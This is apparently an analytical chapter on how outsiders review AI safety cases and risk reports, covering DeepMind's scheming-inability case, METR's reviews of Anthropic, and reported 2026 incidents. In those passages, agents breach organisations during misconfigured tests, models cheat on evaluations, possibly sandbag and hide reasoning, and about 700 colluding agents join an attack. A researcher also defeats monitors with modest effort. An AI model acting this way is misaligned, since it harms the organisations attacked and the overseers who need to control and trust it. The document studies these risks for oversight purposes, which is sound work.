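An experiment could test whether engineers reach different conclusions when asked to argue for safety than when asked to report risk. Researchers would prepare files on several systems, plant serious hazards in some of them, and randomly assign experienced engineers to write either a safety case or a risk report. They would count how many planted hazards each group found. Independent readers would use the documents to decide whether to approve each system, which would show whether the type of document also affects approval decisions.

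Some of the systems would have to be safe. If readers of risk reports rejected twice as many dangerous systems but also twice as many safe ones, the reports might have made them more cautious without improving their judgement. The experiment would also need a fair number of writers. If 60% of those writing safety cases found a given hazard and 80% of those writing risk reports did, researchers would need about 80 writers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

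A broader test would compare systems of regulation. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* interprets Leveson as claiming that people wrongly judge a system acceptably safe more often when they rely on safety cases than when they check off specific precautions. Testing this would require knowing which approved systems were unsafe, but serious accidents are rare. Industries also differ in many other ways, which would complicate the comparison.

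No published experiment seems to have compared the two tasks. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. His own experiment, however, concerns whether the choice of notation influences the structure of an argument. Trouche, Mercier and colleagues found that people accept their own arguments too easily, which would apply to the author of a risk report as well. Before deciding on a launch, a company could run a small version of the experiment by giving two teams the same test results, asking one to argue for safety and the other to report risk, and comparing what they write.

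## What reviewers found in published AI safety arguments

Outside reviewers have examined several safety arguments about frontier models and published their findings. One team used Assurance 2.0 to review a safety case by Google DeepMind. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, reviewed three of Anthropic's risk documents and then wrote its own risk assessment covering four companies. The reviewers had different documents, methods and levels of access, so their results don't allow a fair comparison of the methods. But they give some idea of which errors each kind of review catches.

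### DeepMind's scheming inability case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This is an inability argument, so DeepMind did not have to show that the model's aims were good.

The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, together with the ability to use that knowledge and look for more. Let H mean that the model causes severe harm, S that it has the stealth of a top human, and A that it has at least basic situational awareness. As described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), the argument has the form

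H → (S ∧ A), ¬S ∨ ¬A ⊢ ¬H

DeepMind claimed that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. It supported the first claim by citing earlier research and comparing the model with a human employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as a top human. It supported the second claim with five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

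The argument is valid, and it lets DeepMind succeed by showing that just one ability is missing. But that is enough only if severe harm really does require both. If either ability could be enough by itself, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both:

H → (S ∨ A), ¬S ∧ ¬A ⊢ ¬H

The reviewers recommended this stricter form. If a model could cause severe harm without either ability, for example because an engineer had given it far too much access, no result on these tests would support the conclusion.

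### What the safety case left undefined

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

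The reviewers first studied CAE and Assurance 2.0. Each then read the safety case alone, without a set procedure, and wrote down any doubts. Over the next six weeks, they reviewed it systematically, checking its scope and logic, modelling the system, looking for routes to harm, weighing the evidence and building counter-cases.

One of the reviewers' basic findings was that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In a separate paper, DeepMind had described it as harm serious enough to affect humanity significantly, and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that the developer has to define the term until society agrees on a threshold, because nobody can check a claim about an undefined property. They adopted their own definition, based on British and New York rules: losses above a billion dollars, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

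DeepMind also did not describe the system it was calling safe. It said the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, a company of about 185,000 people whose products reach billions. The reviewers drew up their own outline of a typical deployment, with 11 components that included memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who approve the work. DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model itself. A model that shows little situational awareness in a short test might gain more in use, from its instructions or from notes it kept in earlier sessions.

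The top-level claim was also broader than the argument for it. In the diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the text, it called the model "almost certainly incapable" of causing harm through scheming. Someone who read only the diagram could think that the case also covered harm from a misaligned model that does not try to hide.

### Whether severe harm requires stealth

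The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated two billion dollars or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over 460 million dollars. In both cases, the people responsible had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed, without anyone needing stealth.

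Of these examples, only the CrowdStrike outage contradicts DeepMind's subclaim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers' own definition of severe harm starts at a billion dollars, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that.

DeepMind could also reply that both examples were accidents, whereas its argument concerns a model that intends harm. This reply has limited force because a hostile model could make a change that looks as routine as the CrowdStrike update did. Choosing such a change and disguising its purpose would still take some skill. The examples therefore suggest that a model may need much less stealth than a top human has, but they don't show that it needs none.

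The reviewers then read the research DeepMind had cited, including two works it named as evidence of an expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness. One of the two also discusses failures that don't require such awareness, including reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. DeepMind promised "threat modelling and examples" in its diagram for the subclaim about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees, which they called an intuitive analogy.

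### How much the tests showed

The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the two abilities depends on the test results. The reviewers used confirmation theory to judge how strongly those results supported each claim.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
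| It does not reliably show the behaviour that the awareness tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among the 11 awareness tasks. Nine of the tasks followed one pattern, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file. A model that understood its situation well could still fail such a task by giving up early or using its tools badly.

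The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests gave real support to DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it. In one of the two that counted against the claim, models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56% of the time without being noticed, although the reviewers thought this measured persuasion more than stealth. DeepMind had also acknowledged that the model might have underperformed on purpose, but it had not tried to rule this out.

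The reviewers did not publish likelihood ratios because they thought the probabilities would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. A ratio also would not have settled the main dispute, which was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the results from several angles, but they reported that its outputs "were not directly useful". The team recommends it only if time permits. This verdict is notable because the exercise is part of Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield, a co-author of the paper, helped devise.

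### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's conclusion.

In one counter-case, the reviewers give six arguments against the use of tests, and they consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough. For example, they say that engineers usually require a failure probability of around one in a billion when a system could cause severe harm. By the 3/n rule described earlier, demonstrating this would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. This objection rules out relying on behavioural tests alone, so DeepMind could not have met it by designing better tests.

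Another counter-case is that human oversight can fail. AI agents work faster than employees and can produce more than anyone has time to review, and many copies can share one fault. Reviewers also get tired, ignore frequent alerts and come to trust a system that usually does well. If AI systems help write the software that monitors AI systems, the oversight is no longer independent of them.

The last counter-case resembles Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI developers test the finished model and neglect the rest of the work. The reviewers argue that DeepMind would also have to show that it controls changes to the model, that the test software is trustworthy, that someone has the authority to stop a deployment, and that staff are competent and free to report problems.

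### What the free reading found

The team read the safety case freely before reviewing it in a structured way, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches on the same document. The initial readers already thought the case was incomplete, and their combined notes contained many of the points that the structured review later developed. Members with more experience of AI, model tests and safety assurance found more.

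At the end, the team went back to the initial notes and found four significant points that the structured work had not developed:

- DeepMind tested whether the model was able to scheme and not whether it was inclined to.
- The argument treats the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, although a model could have it in part.
- A model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
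- DeepMind calls the case an inability argument, but its reliance on human oversight suggests a control argument.

The last point is arguably among the most important in the review, because DeepMind would then have to show that the oversight works, which tests of the model cannot do.

The structured work required the reviewers to define severe harm, draw the system's components, trace the routes to harm, and check what the cited papers said. They also went through the argument claim by claim and listed 20 defeaters, each attached to a particular claim. DeepMind had already raised ten of these but had neither resolved them nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. The other ten include the mismatch between the top-level claim and the argument, and the lack of evidence that reviewers and monitors are effective.

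The team did not publish all its initial notes, so it is hard to say which of the new defeaters only the structured method could have found. The comparison also favours the structured method in some ways, because that method took much longer and the same people did both parts. They had finished their training in CAE and Assurance 2.0 just before the free reading, so the training may have influenced even their unstructured notes. A better test would give two similar teams the same number of hours and train only one of them. For now, the review suggests that experienced readers notice many of the main problems quickly, and that a structured method helps them define those problems precisely and support them with evidence.

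### Judging research by a deployment standard

The reviewers weren't sure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a deployment, but they judged it as if it had. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, which describes the model for users, cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 possible reasons for publishing the case, from supporting a deployment to encouraging other researchers.

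This choice affects some of the criticisms. A research paper about new tests does not need a hazard log, a numerical risk target or evidence about the company's safety culture, and DeepMind could fairly say that it never meant to supply them. But other criticisms apply even to a research paper. The claim about human oversight lacks support, the nine tasks are similar to one another, and a claim about what a model could do in deployment needs a description of the deployment.

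DeepMind could have avoided much of the difficulty by stating the purpose of the case, as the reviewers now recommend developers do. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic differed because METR did not apply a formal canon and could ask the company questions. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models as practice for future obligations under its own policy, along with an internal review and one by METR. According to the announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in a way that contributes substantially to a later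 catastrophe.

The report covered nine routes to sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of later models. It also made three general claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks.
2. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks when it takes on complex tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and its judgement on all nine routes, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Anthropic relied partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR thought that a model might learn in training not to write down misaligned reasoning, and that it could do simple reasoning of this kind without writing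 anything. For example, it might recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic had not specified how complex a task had to be for its claim to apply, so METR thought the report might be overconfident about what monitoring would catch.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer with only the published text could have questioned the assumption, but could not have discovered that Anthropic might be mistaken about its own training.

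METR's draft review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic's revisions, the published review listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. METR still had to take much of Anthropic's information on trust. It could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, and it could interview only one employee to verify the company's answers.

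In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR again agreed, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is more critical of the argument. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment.

METR had two main objections. The first was that the model might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them, which Anthropic had not studied in depth. The second was that the assessment had missed bad behaviour that METR knew about. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not used identical checks for the two models. METR did not think that such behaviour showed coherent dangerous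 goals, but an assessment that missed it may also have missed more serious problems.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR preferred specific predictions about which long tasks the model would fail, since people could test those.

Anthropic revised this report too, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues as a result. For example, Anthropic had argued in the earlier version that dangerous goals would mainly come from reinforcement learning, and METR had replied that they could also arise at other stages of training. Anthropic settled some other points in private messages, so outside readers cannot judge those answers. In one message, Anthropic told METR that a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological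 problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR then worried slightly less about that ability, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

METR published reviews of both versions. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original, which shows what Anthropic had written before anyone outside the company corrected it.

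### A survey of 16 employees

The staff survey came up again in May, when METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. Its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its standard tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey. It reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months.

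Five of the 16 had originally given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and later said that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. In March, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. While preparing its next review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) listed this miscount, which its previous review had missed, as a significant issue.

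METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives several other reasons to distrust the survey. The lowest risk participants could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. Sixteen such answers are compatible with a risk of 49% as well as 1%, so they do not show that the risk is very low. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately.

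METR also found that Anthropic had ruled out full automation of AI research by Opus 4.6 but not a dramatic speed-up, which could lead to the same danger. Humans could still choose the direction of the research while AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but that Anthropic should have supported it.

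METR concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It relied mostly on outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. In March, METR had also said that its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

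This matters for anyone who wants to use such reviews before a launch, because Anthropic could not have had evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it would make METR disagree with the main conclusion. The May review has no critical issues, but METR said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some issues as critical. A weak argument can therefore avoid a critical rating if its conclusion happens to be true. To judge whether the company reasons well, readers need the ratings for each step as well as METR's agreement with the result.

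METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and left that issue out of its updated review. As in March, METR published both versions of the review and recommended the original.

### When the assessor writes the argument

In May 2026, METR also published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment that did not start from a developer's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable models at the time, including models they used only internally, along with private information about how they used and monitored these models. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company before publishing the joint report.

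The report concerns "rogue deployments", in which a group of AI agents runs by itself without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence under means (the harmful things agents are able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents inside these companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

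Some of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the researcher defeated the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors could not see the researcher's notes, though they would see an AI model's. With access to the notes, they would have caught the researcher almost at once, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to defeat them.

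When METR reviews Anthropic's argument, Anthropic has already chosen the threats, the claims and most of the evidence. A reviewer can point out a missing threat, as METR did with AI speeding up research without fully automating it, but most of the discussion stays within the company's framework. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR chose the question itself and could ask it of four companies. It assessed each company over a period of time instead of assessing one model at its release, so it could include unreleased models. The report is close to the independent risk report that Greenblatt wanted.

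However, METR is then an author itself and can miss flaws in its own work. It had to decide what "plausibly" meant and which safeguards counted as serious, and somebody else would have to check those decisions. Such a report also doesn't show how well the companies themselves reason, as the miscounted survey and the mistake about training did. METR's two kinds of work are therefore better as complements than as substitutes. Its independence was also limited, since companies could withdraw without public notice and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported or marginal.

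### The incidents of summer 2026

From July 2026, developers disclosed that their AI agents had taken serious unauthorised actions. On 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in mid-July. METR published an investigation of that attack in August.

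The reviewed documents covered other models or other settings.

| Document | Models | Setting | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Internal deployment | The model could not cause severe harm |
| Anthropic's 2025 pilot report | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Internal and external use | Very low risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe |
| Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Internal and external use | Very low risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe |
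| Anthropic's section on automated R&D | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models | R&D in any field | Very low risk of catastrophe |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | The most capable models at four companies in February and March 2026 | Internal use | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not |

The incidents are relevant to some of the premises and to the reviewers' objections, but they do not directly refute any of these conclusions. None of the models that Anthropic named appears in its three reviewed documents, and METR had noted that the section on automated R&D did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. None of the incidents, as reported, caused a catastrophe.

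The DeepMind reviewers had written in April that a researcher might misconfigure a test environment and so let an agent reach real systems. They called this moderately plausible and thought stealth and situational awareness would help the agent but were not necessary. Anthropic's disclosure describes the same kind of mistake, which supports looking for routes to harm that the developer's argument leaves out. But the reviewers listed many routes, and some were likely to resemble whatever happened next, so the match is not an impressive prediction. As far as anyone has reported, the breaches also fell short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, so the premise could still be true for the harms DeepMind meant.

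They had also warned that many copies of a model, each with limited access, might achieve more together if they could communicate. METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. DeepMind relied mostly on tests of one model working alone, which would reveal little about this kind of cooperation. The agents belonged to a different company and were probably much more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the episode is better evidence about the method of testing than about DeepMind's model.

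METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation scored them. This resembles the cheating METR had counted in Opus 4.6, but on a far larger scale. It gives some support to METR's concern in March that minor misbehaviour might be a sign of something worse, though again the evidence comes from another company's agents.

The disclosures weaken METR's argument that the absence of major incidents during the public use of Opus 4.6 was reassuring. Anthropic waited until the end of July to disclose breaches that had begun in April, so for more than three months an outsider could have thought that nothing had happened. A lack of reported incidents is better evidence about a model's public use, where many people are watching, than about tests inside a company.

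METR's Frontier Risk Report was more accurate. It said that small rogue deployments were plausible and that the danger would grow within months. Whether the attack on Hugging Face was a rogue deployment depends on the definition, because OpenAI had started the agents but had not permitted what they did. Either way, many agents acted together against their developer's wishes for some time before anyone stopped them.

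Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August, after these disclosures. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so. METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment in late 2026.

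## What critics need: access, independence and freedom to publish

METR found the mistake about Anthropic's training by questioning the company privately, while other critics had only the published report. People call both kinds of review "open", although they give critics different access.

### Four kinds of openness

A company can be open about a safety argument in at least four ways:

- It publishes the argument.
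- It gives critics the underlying evidence.
- It lets critics publish what they conclude.
- It has to answer them.

Suppose the company publishes its whole argument tree for the coding assistant but keeps the test log private. Outsiders can see that C3.2, the claim that the attempts drew out the model's full ability, has no support, but they can't discover the 12 near misses in the log. If the company shows the log to an auditor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, the auditor finds the near misses but can't tell anyone. If the company lets the auditor publish, the public learns about them too, but the company can still launch without responding. Preventing that would require a rule such as "no launch until the company has replied in writing to each serious objection".

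Real reviews have had similar gaps. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, a lot of evidence by the field's standards. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public post.

Access can also be too limited to support a conclusion. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement about GPT-4 from when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to the statement, ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

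### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason clearly applies to the coding assistant, because a full account of the red team's attacks, including which ones nearly worked, would be useful to an attacker.

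Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the same fact can matter to both competitors and critics. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes these disputes, citing a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies. Model architecture, the internal design of a model, is one example. A new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so an evaluator who cannot see the architecture may find it hard to judge how much a monitor will miss. But the architecture is also one of the things a rival would most like to copy.

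Reviewers also learn less from some tests once they are public. If the company published its proxy tasks, solutions might end up in the training data of its next model. That model could then pass the tasks from memory and look more capable than it is. A company that wanted a good result could instead train the model to fail those particular tasks. A model that has read about a scenario is also more likely to recognise it as a test.

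This is a reason to delay publishing the tasks, but not to withhold them from everyone. The company could publish a few samples, show reviewers the full set, and release the rest when it stops using them. Reviewers could also write tasks that the company never sees, which would guard against it training models specifically to pass the test.

### Controlled disclosure and redaction

The usual compromise is controlled disclosure, in which the company shows sensitive material to a few trusted reviewers, who publish their conclusions but not the material. The reviewers must therefore keep secrets. The precautions METR (2026) describes include limiting most logins to pre-approved devices and letting researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to access. These precautions matter because attackers target reviewers too. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key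 giving access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

The companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. But an employee with doubts about a safety argument may not voice them in front of a company observer, and the ban would make it harder to produce assessments like METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies.

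Redaction, or removing passages before publication, needs rules as well, since the company could otherwise remove whatever embarrasses it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR applied four tests to the redactions:

1. Scope: what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does METR agree with Anthropic's public reasons for removing it?
3. Balance: do the redactions reasonably weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency?
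4. Materiality: do any of them bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic justified four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that "public safety and operational security" would have been a better label for the fifth. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. METR (2025) had applied the same tests to Anthropic's pilot report and also found the redactions justified on balance.

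Suppose the company removes two passages from its report on the coding assistant and labels both redactions "public safety". One passage describes an attack that nearly worked, and the other gives the number of near misses, which was 12. The label fits the first passage, and a reviewer who has read it can tell the public that it contains instructions. Knowing the number of near misses would not help an attacker, so the second redaction fails the justification test. It also fails the materiality test, because the near misses are a reason to doubt that the model is incapable.

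METR's tests have two weak points. METR treats a redaction as material only if it bears on METR's disagreements with the report, so a redacted passage could be essential to a claim METR accepts and still pass. The tests also covered only the report's text. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published the information it sent METR privately, some of which led METR to drop objections.

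The material removed from a later report mattered more. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and had interviewed staff, but Anthropic's redactions limited the detail it could give about the estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

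That is a serious reason, and it would apply to almost any detailed evidence on the subject. Readers have to trust METR's estimate and Anthropic's decision to withhold the basis for it. A second team with the same access could at least check whether it reached the same figure.

### When criticism discourages publication

A company that publishes a detailed safety case can expose itself to embarrassing criticism that it would avoid by publishing nothing. Google DeepMind published its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its reviewers listed 20 defeaters. If the public responds to such a list mainly with scorn, other companies may decide not to publish.

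Evaluators also worry about losing developers' cooperation, and this influences what they write. METR and Redwood Research told readers of their report on the Hugging Face attack that they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. According to Reuters, this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but said that apart from the redactions they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

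It is unclear how gentle evaluators need to be when they criticize companies. The Hugging Face report alarmed the public and brought OpenAI months of bad publicity, yet OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. This suggests that evaluators may be able to criticize companies slightly more freely than they think. But one case does not show that companies will tolerate any amount of criticism, especially since OpenAI was under heavy political pressure by then.

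METR's offer to let companies withdraw silently creates a different problem. If companies can withdraw when they dislike a draft, the published reports will come disproportionately from companies that liked theirs. An evaluator could reduce this bias by announcing the participants at the start. Critics can also help by being at least as hard on companies that publish nothing as on those that publish a flawed argument.

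### Who pays, who chooses and who controls the findings

A reviewer who depends on a company has a reason to go easy on it. METR mostly avoids depending on companies for money. NDTV reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no fees for its work, although companies give it access to models and credits for using them, which it also uses for research and engineering. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so no single company could easily close it down by withdrawing support.

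However, donations can't buy an evaluator such as METR access to an unreleased model. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that annoys a company may not be invited back, which would leave it with little to report.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. A company can benefit from this even if every evaluator is honest, because competent reviewers differ in what they look for and how much evidence they demand. If the company with the coding assistant knows that one team always runs fine-tuning tests and another rarely does, it can influence the result just by choosing between them.

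AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on these problems, sets out five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control and no other significant business with the developers. Companies should bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree. Methods, findings and terms of access should be public, with time-limited redactions for a few stated reasons. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would continue despite such findings. Evaluators should also have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. More than 100 researchers and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the letter on 18 September, and the number had passed 200 by October.

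The signatories want evaluators to have direct access to a company's board. This would help with the duty to answer, since a board can demand a reply from managers. But the five conditions mostly cover access and publication, and a company could meet them all and still ignore the findings.

### Credit ratings and licensed verifiers

Some policy proposals would have the government license reviewers to make them less dependent on developers. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy analyst Keller Scholl, describes and criticises a version from Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom. The government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license independent verification organisations to apply them. Developers could join voluntarily, and those that earned a certificate would get some protection from legal liability. A verifier that failed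 to ensure that developers met the standards could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed something similar.

Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If the agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. An honest agency would have lost customers at once, whereas the penalty for generous ratings came years later and was never large enough to threaten a firm's survival. The government had also certified these agencies.

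Accountants are Scholl's other example. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after it failed to stop the fraud at Enron, so a damaged reputation can ruin a bad auditor. But governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. In both industries, much of the loss from bad work fell on people who had not hired the auditor.

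Scholl thinks AI could be worse, because customers may not want strict verification. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code, but an AI customer may assume that the maker of a lightly checked system concentrated on useful features instead, particularly if most of the danger falls on other people.

The economics are easy to illustrate with invented numbers. A verifier earns $10 million from the company with the coding assistant, which will go elsewhere if it doesn't get its certificate. The verifier's licence is worth $100 million. It doubts the safety argument, and thinks that the chance of a serious attack is 2% if the argument is wrong. Even if the regulator revoked the licence after every attack, the verifier's expected loss from approving a bad argument would be

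0.02 × $100 million = $2 million

This is less than the fee, so a verifier that cares only about money will approve. To deter it, the chance of losing the licence would have to exceed 10%. A regulator might reach that figure by inspecting the verifier's work, but could never reach it by waiting for accidents. For an inspection, it could re-examine a sample of certificates, or submit safety cases with planted errors and see which ones the verifier passes.

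Freedman argues that licensing would keep technical findings separate from political decisions about what to do with them. Supporters also expect competition between verifiers to produce better ways of measuring safety. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a verifier could impose meaningful penalties on a developer instead of having to either approve the work or lose a client. Scholl complains that Fathom's version lacks this power. He also doubts that verification can keep facts out of politics, and points to vaccines, which remain politically controversial even though they are safe.

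Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive improvement. But a regulator could keep verifiers competing to detect errors by giving more assignments to those that find more planted ones. Scholl is right that without that incentive, verifiers would tend to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost.

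Scholl's argument is strongest against a market in which developers choose and pay their verifiers and penalties come only after disasters, and weaker against licensing in general. He does not propose an alternative, and government inspection would have its own problems, such as hiring inspectors who understand frontier models.

### The promises of September 2026 and what followed

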